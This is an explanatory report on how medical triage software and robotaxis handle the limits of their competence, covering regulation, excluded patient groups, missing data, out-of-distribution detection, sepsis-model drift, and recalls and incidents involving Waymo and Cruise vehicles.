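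Annalise Enterprise, which the FDA (2026) cleared in March 2026, moves scans up the radiologists' list if they show signs of a recent infarct (brain tissue killed by a lack of blood). As another safeguard, it never lowers a scan's priority. A scan can still wait longer when others move ahead of it. If each scan takes five minutes to read, the fourth patient on the list normally waits 15 minutes, but waits 30 if the software moves three later scans ahead.

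That patient could have a brainstem infarct, which is outside the software's intended use. A limit that the maker sets for good technical reasons can thus delay care for the patients it excludes. The FDA listed this kind of delay as a risk when it reviewed ContaCT.

### What the rules say about stated limits

Under 21 CFR 892.2080, the US rule for this class of software, the label must describe the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners, the requirements for input images, and the situations in which the device may fail. It must also summarise the test results, with their statistical uncertainty and a breakdown by subgroup, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*. The test data must include enough cases from important patient groups to show how the device performs on each. A rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations,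 also requires makers of a related class of imaging software to describe when it may fail.

Under the definition of the class, software also may not remove a scan from the reading queue, and normal care "remains the default option for all cases". This is a stronger protection than a list of exclusions because it also covers situations that nobody thought to list.

The US rule requires the maker to describe the limits but does not require software that enforces them. ContaCT has an automatic filter, but a maker could meet the same labelling duty with a paragraph in the manual. The European Commission's guidelines for automated vehicles, by contrast, require the vehicle to enforce its own limits.

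In the US, some software that makes recommendations from patient records is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for those recommendations themselves. Software that analyses medical images is not exempt. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, report that FDA guidance from January 2026 clarified the boundary between exempt and regulated software and classed autonomous agents as regulated. They also criticise the agency's draft guidance of January 2025 for relying on average performance figures, from which a clinician can't judge how reliable the system is for a particular patient.

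In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to state a device's purpose, indications, contraindications, intended patients and intended users in its instructions for use. The AI Act of 2024 lists emergency patient-triage systems among its high-risk uses. Its Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that explain the system's limits of performance and any foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health.

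### The unwritten limits of a triage model

A research model usually comes without a label, so a hospital that wants to use one has to work out its limits from the data. The model that Raita and colleagues published is limited to adults with complete readings, but several other limits are less obvious:

- **Years.** The visits date from 2007 to 2015, before the covid pandemic changed who came to emergency departments.
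- **Hospitals.** The survey covered general hospitals in the United States and left out military and veterans' hospitals.
- **Patients who stayed.** Raita and colleagues dropped 6,350 visits by people who left before anyone saw them or against medical advice.
- **Medical history.** The model takes patients' existing illnesses from ICD-9 diagnosis codes, which US hospitals stopped using for new visits in October 2015. Hospitals usually assign such codes after a visit, so a triage nurse may know less than the model expects.

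Raita and colleagues found that the patients they excluded were broadly similar to those they kept. That is reassuring about the averages, but it doesn't show that the model works on the excluded patients, because nobody tested it on them.

A model published in October 2026 has a limit that no one can check at triage. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records from one Chinese hospital to predict which patients would die or need intensive care, resuscitation or similar treatment within 72 hours. They narrowed the records in several steps.

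| Step | Visits left |
|---|---|
| All emergency visits, 2022 to 2025 | 229,245 |
| Adults with a standard electronic triage record | 61,384 |
| Went on to observation or hospital-based care | 2,518 |
| Records matched across the hospital's databases | 2,247 |
| After all other exclusions | 1,842 |

The third row depends on what happens after triage. Only 4 per cent of the adults with a triage record went on to observation or hospital-based care, and the triage nurse does not yet know which patients will. If the hospital ran the model on every adult at triage, about 24 of every 25 would belong to a group that the model's developers excluded.

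The study included only patients entering further care, which affects how often the model's alarms are correct. In the study, 11.6 per cent of patients had a critical event, and in one test 28.6 per cent of the patients the model flagged went on to have one. If only 1 per cent of all adults at triage had such an event and the model were otherwise equally accurate, only 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The study's title states the restriction, and Wu and colleagues call for tests on new patients before any clinical use.

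Most of these exclusions make sense in research. Wu and colleagues removed 74 patients who were transferred to other hospitals before their outcome was clear, and 92 more whose outcome they could not verify. Researchers cannot score a prediction without knowing the outcome. But hospitals still have to triage patients who will need a transfer, and some may need one because their case is too serious for that hospital. When a hospital adopts the model, it needs a rule for each excluded group on whether to withhold the score, show it with a warning, or test the model on those patients first.

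### When a reading is missing

Wu and colleagues checked 2,134 patients and excluded 126 (5.9 per cent) because at least one reading or other required item was missing. Each item was missing for only a few patients. For example, breathing rate was missing for 2.0 per cent, oxygen saturation for 2.3 per cent and pain score for 3.3 per cent.

The excluded patients were missing 352 items in total, an average of nearly three each, which suggests that something about the visit made staff skip several items at once. Perhaps the patient was confused, or needed treatment before staff could finish the form. If so, excluding incomplete records removes some of the patients for whom triage matters most.

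A model in daily use still has to do something with an empty field. Many programs fill it with a number, either a code such as 0 or 999 or a typical value from the training data. The danger is easiest to see in a simple model with one reading. Let p be the chance of a critical outcome and s the oxygen saturation in per cent:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −4 + 0.2 × (98 − s)

Suppose a patient's true saturation is 85 per cent, which is dangerously low, but nobody has entered it.

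| What the program enters | Value of s | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| The true reading | 85 | 20% |
| Zero | 0 | Almost 100% |
| A code for "missing" | 999 | Almost 0% |
| The median in Raita and colleagues' data | 98 | 1.8% |

The two codes produce absurd results, which staff may notice. The error from using the median is harder to notice because the result, 1.8 per cent, looks reasonable. With the 2 per cent cut-off from the earlier triage example, this patient would stay in the ordinary queue, although the true reading would have put them well above the cut-off.

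A range check catches some of these errors. Raita and colleagues removed records with impossible values, such as a saturation above 100 per cent or a pulse above 300. The limits they list are all upper limits, so they would catch the 999 but not the zero. A lower limit is harder to set for some readings, because a pulse of zero could mean that nobody took the pulse or that the patient's heart has stopped.

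Some models can learn from the fact that a value is missing. If nurses tend to skip blood pressure readings for patients they rush to treatment, a model that receives a separate "missing" marker can learn to treat a missing reading as a sign of danger. This stops working if the nurses' habits change. On a very busy night, for example, they may also skip the reading for patients with minor injuries, and the model will then overestimate those patients' risk.

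A better check is to calculate the risk across the whole range of plausible values for the missing reading, and to abstain only if the reading could change the decision. In the example, the risk is 40 per cent at a saturation of 80 per cent and 1.2 per cent at a saturation of 100 per cent. The cut-off of 2 per cent lies between these risks, so the system should abstain and ask the nurse to measure the saturation. If the patient's other readings put the risk above 2 per cent at every plausible saturation, the system can flag the patient at once.

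### When clinicians want a system to abstain

In June 2026, LaRocco and colleagues published a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. The questions were about AI that issues prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one, so the results apply to triage only by analogy.

Two-thirds of the clinicians (67.4 per cent) would not permit such a system unless it stopped and passed the case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold. The clinicians also compared two versions of this safeguard with having none, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). The average score was 3.71 with calibrated confidence and 2.06 with uncalibrated confidence. They seem to consider a badly calibrated threshold more dangerous than no threshold, perhaps because it gives false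 reassurance.

LaRocco and colleagues then described two uncertain cases and asked what the system should show the clinician who takes over. In one, the evidence did not favour any of several treatments, and in the other, the system had data on too few similar patients. These cases resemble Schuster's ambiguity and outlier abstention, respectively.

| What to show | Evidence favours no treatment | Too few similar patients |
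|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Clinicians wanted the system to withhold a prediction mainly when a case was beyond its capabilities, and even then fewer than half chose this. When the choice between treatments was close, most still wanted to see the options.

Participants did not agree on who should set the threshold. Regulators, independent boards and similar bodies together received 59.5 per cent of the votes. AI companies received 5.3 per cent, although the maker normally writes the limits on intended use.

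The survey is clearly limited because most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and they judged written scenarios instead of working with a real system. The 67.4 per cent figure also doesn't measure support for autonomous prescribing with the safeguard in place. Only 23.5 per cent supported prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, even for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs to patients without complex conditions. LaRocco and colleagues did not test how clinicians would feel about taking over a case with too little time to review it, which is the usual situation in an emergency department.

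### "Humble" medical AI

Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads a group that wants medical software to show its limits during use. In January 2026 the group published a framework called BODHI. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the framework with a largely fictional system that reads the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old. The system reports a 72 per cent chance of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 percentage points, and adds that its training data came mostly from younger patients.

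With this warning, the system applies its stated limits to the current patient. A label might mention the shortage of older patients on page 40 of a manual, where a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to read it.

The framework sorts cases by their complexity and by how much harm an error could do. In a simple case with little at stake, the system mostly answers directly. It should seek more information as a case becomes more unusual, and defer more readily to a human as the stakes rise. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues developed these rules from existing literature and historical cases and did not test them on data.

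A second paper followed in March. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes the main component of the paper's framework, the Epistemic Virtue Score, which checks whether a model's confidence fits the evidence and the complexity of the case. If the confidence is too high, the system pauses and requests a specific test or more patient history, or recommends a specialist. The group is building the framework into systems based on MIMIC, a hospital database that Celi helped create, and plans to introduce it to clinicians in the Beth Israel Lahey Health network. MIT News mentions emergency treatment as another possible use.

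Requesting a particular test fits the clinicians' wish for different responses to different kinds of doubt. For emergency care, however, the BODHI framework lacks time as a third dimension. It calls for the most questions and the most deference in unusual, life-threatening cases, where delay also does the most harm. If the system requests a blood test that takes an hour, it also has to specify what staff should do for the patient during that hour.

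The framework also depends on the system being able to detect a mismatch between its training data and the patient. The fictional X-ray system could do this easily because it had the patient's age and the ages in its training data. Detecting a mismatch would be much harder if the patient differed in a way that nobody had recorded. MIT News notes that many people, such as those in rural areas with poor access to care, never enter the datasets.

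## Can a system tell that it has left its domain?

Every rule for withholding a prediction needs a trigger. An abstaining model responds when its confidence falls, a runtime monitor responds when it measures a gap that is too short, and a fixed limit applies when the system detects a condition outside the permitted range. If the trigger never occurs, the system continues as if it were still inside its domain. The operator may notice the failure from reports or video, but only after the car has, for example, driven past traffic cones.

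### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's recall report 26E035. The first entry was in Phoenix on 11 April. Five more followed on 19 April, and Waymo's safety committee began meeting about the problem the next day. After seven more in the Bay Area on 18 May, the committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving for the second time.

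In the first version of the June recall, dated 17 June by NHTSA, Waymo promised software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car was already in one. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that Waymo returned to freeways on 29 July, in Phoenix, about a month after the 25 June date in the company's filing.

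Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again about three months after the new software had reached every car. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing recall 26E086, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reportedly narrowed the cars' operating scope on 6 November and limited it further after the 9th. If so, the narrower scope still included roads where the cars could not recognise a closure.

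Two incidents in that period led to California's ban. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the dates, citing a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. These entries are separate from the three of 9 November and probably belong to the first eight. On 6 November, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

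Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. A Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past the patrol car, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles before it stayed behind them.

The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November, and the freeway ban became public on the 17th. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a statement in which the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones. The department said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency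 vehicles and other road situations.

The department could restrict only freeway driving because of rules it had adopted on 28 April. In a briefing for a June hearing, the California State Assembly (2026) called the rules the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018.

Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The Straits Times reports that the company filed recall 26E086 on 19 November and was still working on a remedy. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

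The two recalls together describe 24 entries, and people generally had to notice what the cars missed. The company took nine days to begin reviewing the first Phoenix entry and one day to respond in May. California's order came 41 days after 1 October. Outside detection can limit how often a failure happens, but it doesn't protect workers who are in the lane the first time.

The entries were also rare, which makes automatic detection harder. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so there were about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, with one entry for every 260,000 trips. (The rate on freeways alone must be higher, because most of the network is city streets.) A detector that wrongly stopped one trip in 1,000 would interrupt 500 trips a week to catch about two real entries.

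### The officer who went out of view

Recall 26E087, which Waymo filed on the same day, concerns a car that detected a reason to wait and then proceeded as if that reason had gone. On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that an officer signalled to the car and it stopped completely at the line. Cross-traffic then hid the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

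The officer's instruction still applied while the officer was out of view. The most likely explanation is that the software used only current sensor data to determine whether to wait, instead of storing the instruction until someone cancelled it. This is an inference from the car's behaviour, but it fits the sequence of events well.

Suppose officers hold a line of traffic for 40 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If passing traffic hides the officer for five seconds, the chance that the hold ends in that time is 1 − e<sup>−5/40</sup>, or about 12 per cent. The car should therefore have put the chance that it still had to wait at about 88 per cent. Software without memory uses only the current view, which shows an intersection with no officer, where the chance that someone is directing traffic is normally close to zero.

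Engineers can prevent this with a stored hold:

1. When an officer signals the car to stop, the software records the instruction and the officer's position.
2. It keeps the instruction while the officer is hidden.
3. It cancels the instruction only when an officer waves the car on, or when the car has a clear view of the area and nobody is directing traffic.
4. If neither happens within a set time, the car asks for remote assistance.

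The last step is necessary because the officer may leave while out of view, and the car would otherwise wait for a signal that never comes.

Uber's car in Tempe had a related fault. It discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo also mentioned a feature that keeps cars from impeding priority vehicles, so the cause may have been a competing goal rather than a lack of memory.

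Waymo began sending out its update for hand signals in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. Only use on the road will show whether the update works. There is reason for caution, because most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo installed its school-bus update.

### Why the trigger does not come

A classifier divides a total probability of 100 per cent among the answers on its list. If the list contains only "open lane" and "closed lane", the classifier has to treat a patrol car weaving across a freeway as one or the other, and it may assign that answer a high probability.

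A model can become more confident as its input moves away from the training data, because of how it calculates a probability. A simple classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score z, and converts the score with 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). A score of 2 gives a probability of 88 per cent. If all the inputs double, the score becomes 4 and the probability 98 per cent. If they double again, the probability rises to 99.97 per cent, even though the input is now further from anything in the training data.

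Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that something similar happens in neural networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network's confidence approaches 100 per cent far enough from the training data in almost any direction. Camera images can't go infinitely far because pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't show that every strange image produces high confidence, but it does mean that low confidence can't be relied on to reveal strange images.

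A fixed limit on closed lanes has the same weakness, because the car needs learned software to recognise the cones. Suppose that software misses one closure in 1,000. If a second check with different sensors also missed one in 1,000, and its errors were independent of the first's, only one closure in a million would go undetected. A second check that used the same software would miss the same closures, so one in 1,000 would still go undetected.

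Maps are an independent source of information, but they can be out of date. The work zones in Phoenix were planned in advance, so someone knew where and when the lanes would close. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to better identify planned zones. But if a company updates its map once a day, the information is 12 hours old on average, and a crew that works from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. can put out its cones and collect them between two updates. Officers decide on a traffic break minutes before it starts, so no map will show it.

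Even correct detection may not be enough, as Waymo's flood recall showed.

### Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have developed detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike a model's training data. The simplest, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017, flags an input when the model's highest predicted probability is below a threshold.

The energy score, from a 2020 paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses the raw scores that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose a network gives "open lane" a raw score of 10 and "closed lane" 2. The probability of "open lane" is 99.97 per cent. If the raw scores are 2 and −6, the probability is exactly the same, because only the difference between them matters. The energy method instead calculates:

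log(e<sup>z₁</sup> + e<sup>z₂</sup>)

This gives about 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. If familiar images usually score around 10, the second image may be unfamiliar, even though the two probabilities are identical.

Distance methods compare a new input with the training data directly. The network first reduces each image to a list of features. The detector then measures how far the new features, f, are from the average for the nearest class, μ:

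D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, a value of 70 gives a D of 4. A variant measures the distance to the nearest training examples, which helps when a class has several distinct forms. Both methods can fail if the network gives a strange image features similar to those of ordinary images.

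Another approach, called outlier exposure, is to train the detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. It often works well on inputs similar to those examples, but someone has to choose which examples to use.

A more intuitive method, though one that can fail badly, is to train a model to estimate how probable each image is and reject the improbable ones. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than those photographs.

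OpenOOD, a public benchmark, compares many of these methods on the same images. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The benchmark divides the unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which are very different from it. The approximate results below are for a standard network trained on 1,000 kinds of object, and come from version 1.5 of the benchmark, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues published in 2023.

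| Method | Far images | Near images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 85% | 76% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 90% | 71% |
| ASH, which removes weak signals inside the network | 96% | 78% |

The newer methods are much better than the baseline on far images. On near images, ASH beats the baseline by only two points, and the distance method falls below it. Later methods have gained a few more points on near images. No method was best on every dataset.

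Tests on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data are a better guide to how a detector will handle closed lanes than tests on very different images. Cones, lorries, workers and asphalt are all common in driving data, so a work zone differs from an ordinary road mainly in how they are arranged. A detector that looks for unfamiliar objects might therefore miss a work zone. It might also flag an advertising balloon beside the road, which makes no difference to how the car should drive.

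### What a detector cannot learn

Better engineering alone cannot fix some of these failures. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied detectors that learn only from familiar inputs but must perform nearly as well as possible whatever unfamiliar inputs appear. They proved that no learning method can guarantee this if the unfamiliar inputs may be of any kind and can overlap with the familiar ones.

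As a simplified example, suppose half of a car's training images show dry roads and half show wet ones. The car is then used in two cities, and in each, half of the situations it meets are unfamiliar. Every unfamiliar situation looks like an ordinary dry road in the first city and an ordinary wet road in the second.

In the dry-looking city, the best detector flags every image of a dry road. It catches all the unfamiliar situations but wrongly flags half of the familiar ones, so it is wrong 25 per cent of the time. In the other city, it misses every unfamiliar situation and wrongly flags half of the familiar ones, so it is wrong 75 per cent of the time. A detector that flags wet roads instead is wrong 75 per cent of the time in the dry-looking city and 25 per cent in the other.

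The training images are the same for both cities, so they contain no information about which detector to choose, and more images of the same kind would not help. For any detector, the two error rates add up to 100 per cent, so at least one is 50 per cent or more, twice the best rate for that city.

Useful detectors are still possible under the theorem. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as some cases where these don't overlap with familiar ones. But engineers then have to assume something about what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. This makes abstaining when uncertain less different from fixing limits in advance, because both depend on what people anticipated.

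### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Hospitals face the same problem when their patients change. The Epic Sepsis Model repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US medical-records company Epic Systems developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The model already performed worse than expected before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they used, it missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis and flagged 18 per cent of all patients. Part of the gap in AUROC may come from different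 definitions of sepsis rather than the change of hospital.

A second study by Wong and colleagues tracked the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after their first covid cases. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Fever and fast breathing are signs of both sepsis and covid. The model had learned from patients who could not have had covid, and it had no way to detect that its patients had changed.

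Here the operator could easily notice the change, because the alert rate can be measured before any patient's outcome is known. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients, of whom 9 per cent, or 45, normally have an alert on a given day. If alerts are independent between patients, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 6. A rise to 21 per cent would mean 105 alerts, more than nine standard deviations above normal, so a simple chart would show it on the first day.

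The chart can't show whether the model is wrong or the patients are sicker. Both were plausible in 2020, since many covid patients were seriously ill, and clinicians had to examine the flagged patients to find out. The total on the chart may also stay the same when the model fails, if it starts to miss patients in one group and raises extra false alarms in another.

Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported that the company had changed how the model defines the start of sepsis and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it doesn't protect a hospital against later changes in its own patients or records, so someone still has to watch the alert rate and decide when to retrain the model.

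### Limits that need little perception

Supporters of fixed limits can answer much of this by choosing limits that the car can check without interpreting a scene. The company can enforce a "no freeways" rule, for example, by never planning a route that uses a freeway. Such a rule would have kept the cars out of all 24 closures, whether or not their software recognised cones.

Waymo has several times used coarse limits based on the weather. The forecast can be wrong, but these limits don't require a car to judge how deep the water is. NHTSA confirmed that Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads was to tighten the weather constraints on its service and update its maps, and every affected car had the change by 20 April. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather, SFist (2026) reports.

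Suspending freeway service takes away rides on roads where the car would usually have driven well. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas, and all five lost them. The loss is greatest for long trips. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when freeway service began in November 2025, Waymo also announced that it would extend rides down the Peninsula into San Jose, including the city's airport. During the pause in May, passengers could not take a freeway route to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend.

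Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* predicts that the pause will affect routes, journey times and the cost of a ride compared with Uber or Lyft. A 30 km trip takes 18 minutes at 100 km/h on a freeway, but 51 minutes at an average of 35 km/h on city streets, even if the distance is the same. The passenger loses 33 minutes, and the car can serve fewer people in a day.

Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that city trips, which made up most of the service, continued, including those of more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone. Giving up the freeway trips seems reasonable, given 11 entries in six weeks, no working remedy, and the risk to people in work zones who had not chosen to take part.

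The ban may also move some risk to city streets. A Waymo engineering director told reporters at the launch that freeway collisions are more severe because of the speed. The same trip on city streets is slower but passes more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. Nobody has published figures comparing the risks of the two routes for these trips.

A coarse limit works only where the hazard matches something on a map or in a forecast. Police can direct traffic at any junction, so excluding every place where a car might meet an officer would end the service. In those situations, the car still has to recognise the signal and keep it in memory.

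## Is stopping a safe default on the road?

When a car detects that it cannot continue, its last resort is to stop. Engineers have usually assumed that stopping is safe, because a stationary car can't run anyone over and a person has time to look at the problem.

That assumption covers only what the car might hit. Other vehicles can also hit the car or get stuck behind it, and the risk of each depends on the road. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop from 25 mph, but 114 metres from 65 mph. Most drivers on a city street can see a stopped car from 27 metres away, while a bend or a lorry on a freeway can hide one until the driver is too close to stop. In cities, where robotaxis do most of their driving, the main harm from a stop is therefore blocking other vehicles.

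Suppose an emergency vehicle uses a certain street once every ten hours on average, at random times. A car that blocks the street for two minutes has a 0.3 per cent chance of delaying one, and a car that blocks it for 30 minutes has a 5 per cent chance. The risk would be tolerable if stops were unrelated to emergencies, but driving software often misreads flashing lights, flares and officers on foot, so a car is most likely to stop where an ambulance is already on its way.

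### Cars that froze

At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a shooting outside a bar in Austin, Texas, left three people dead and more than a dozen injured. Footage shows a Waymo robotaxi stopped across the middle of the road, temporarily blocking emergency vehicles from reaching the scene, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). A police officer arrived shortly afterwards and moved it. Land Line does not report how long the blockage lasted, or that it made anyone's injuries worse.

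A car is usually crosswise on a road only in the middle of a turn, so this one had probably stopped while turning. A robotaxi is nearly five metres long, so it blocks one lane if it stops in line with the traffic, but most of a two-lane street if it stops crosswise.

An earlier, longer case occurred in August 2025, when a driverless car became stranded near an active grass fire by Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. The account comes from Senator Dave Cortese's office, whose *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* cites the case to support his own bill and doesn't describe any resulting harm.

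In both cases an officer solved the problem by moving the car, which will be harder with some newer robotaxis. Zoox, for example, builds a robotaxi with no manual controls. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the company received federal permission in July 2026 to deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles a year for two years.

### Cars that drove into the scene

On 8 July 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). The letter describes cars that drove directly into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. It does not name any companies or give dates, durations or a count, so it shows that the regulator considers the problem common but not how common it is.

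The letter calls the failure a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a weakness that isn't a breakdown. It also rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers therefore have to design for them before launch, rather than treat them as unknown hazards that will turn up in service.

The letter marked a change of tone from a few months earlier, when NHTSA's administrator, Morrison, described cars that stop in their lane for no apparent reason as "odd and annoying". In *National AV Safety Forum*, he contrasted this with "genuinely unsafe" behaviour that calls for enforcement. An in-lane stop may well be only annoying on an empty street, but it is dangerous in front of an ambulance, and the car often can't distinguish the two situations.

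Cars that freeze and cars that drive into a scene need different remedies.

| | Car froze in the way | Car drove into the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Austin, 1 March 2026 | Waymo's car at the traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| What failed | The fallback | Detection of the scene, or the response to it |
| What helps | A quick way to move the car aside | Better recognition of lights and cones, or an electronic no-entry zone |
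| What makes it worse | Stopping more readily | Driving on more readily |

Suppose a fleet encounters flashing lights 1,000 times, and the road ahead is closed in 100 of them. With one setting, the cars drive into 10 of the closed scenes and stop needlessly at 9 of the 900 open ones. Engineers then make the software more cautious, and the cars enter only 2 closed scenes but stop needlessly at 90 open ones. The change prevents 8 intrusions and adds 81 stops near emergency vehicles. Whether it is an improvement depends on how quickly a stopped car can get out of the way.

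### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Moving out of the way can also be the wrong response. Cruise, at the time General Motors' robotaxi company, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They describe the following sequence:

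1. At about 9:30 p.m., a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane crossed Market Street on a green light.
2. A woman was crossing on the far side against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
3. The Cruise car braked but hit her at nearly 19 mph, and then came to a stop.
4. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.
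5. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before it stopped again.

She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the lane for other traffic, but the software applied this rule when no such impact had occurred. Exponent found that a camera on the car's left side still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track them, so it planned its route as if the space under and beside the car were empty. Waymo's car made a similar mistake when it moved off after losing sight of a police officer.

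Every fallback makes assumptions about the surroundings, and pulling over makes more of them than staying put. Let q be the chance that a person is under the car or against it. Suppose moving in that case does 1,000 units of harm, and blocking the lane for a few minutes does 1 unit. Pulling over is the better choice only if:

1,000q < 1

Moving the car is justified only if q is below 0.1 per cent. No engineer could defend such a low figure after the car has hit something the software has not identified. The car should stay where it is until a person has checked, unless staying is also deadly, as on a level crossing.

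The uncertainty that triggers a fallback also affects which fallback the system chooses. Engineers can reduce the danger by having the car choose the action that does the least harm across all plausible situations, instead of the best action for the most likely one. Cruise adopted a simple version of this in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after a collision of this kind.

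The Cruise case is the best evidence for stopping. If the car had stayed in its lane after the first stop, it would have blocked traffic but would not have dragged the woman. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### A floor for the minimal risk condition

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on the SAE definitions, argues that some stops are too poor to count as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after robotaxis stopped in intersections and travel lanes during the San Francisco blackout, he says he has spent four years trying to add a "floor" to the concept in SAE J3016.

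Smith's argument depends on the requirement that a level 4 system reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Suppose a car meets something it can't interpret and waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits, Smith would classify it as level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better classification, because the system has relied on a person to complete its fallback.

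Texas law permits driving without a human in the car only if the vehicle is capable of level 4 or 5 automation. A robotaxi reclassified as level 3 because of how it stops would lose that permission.

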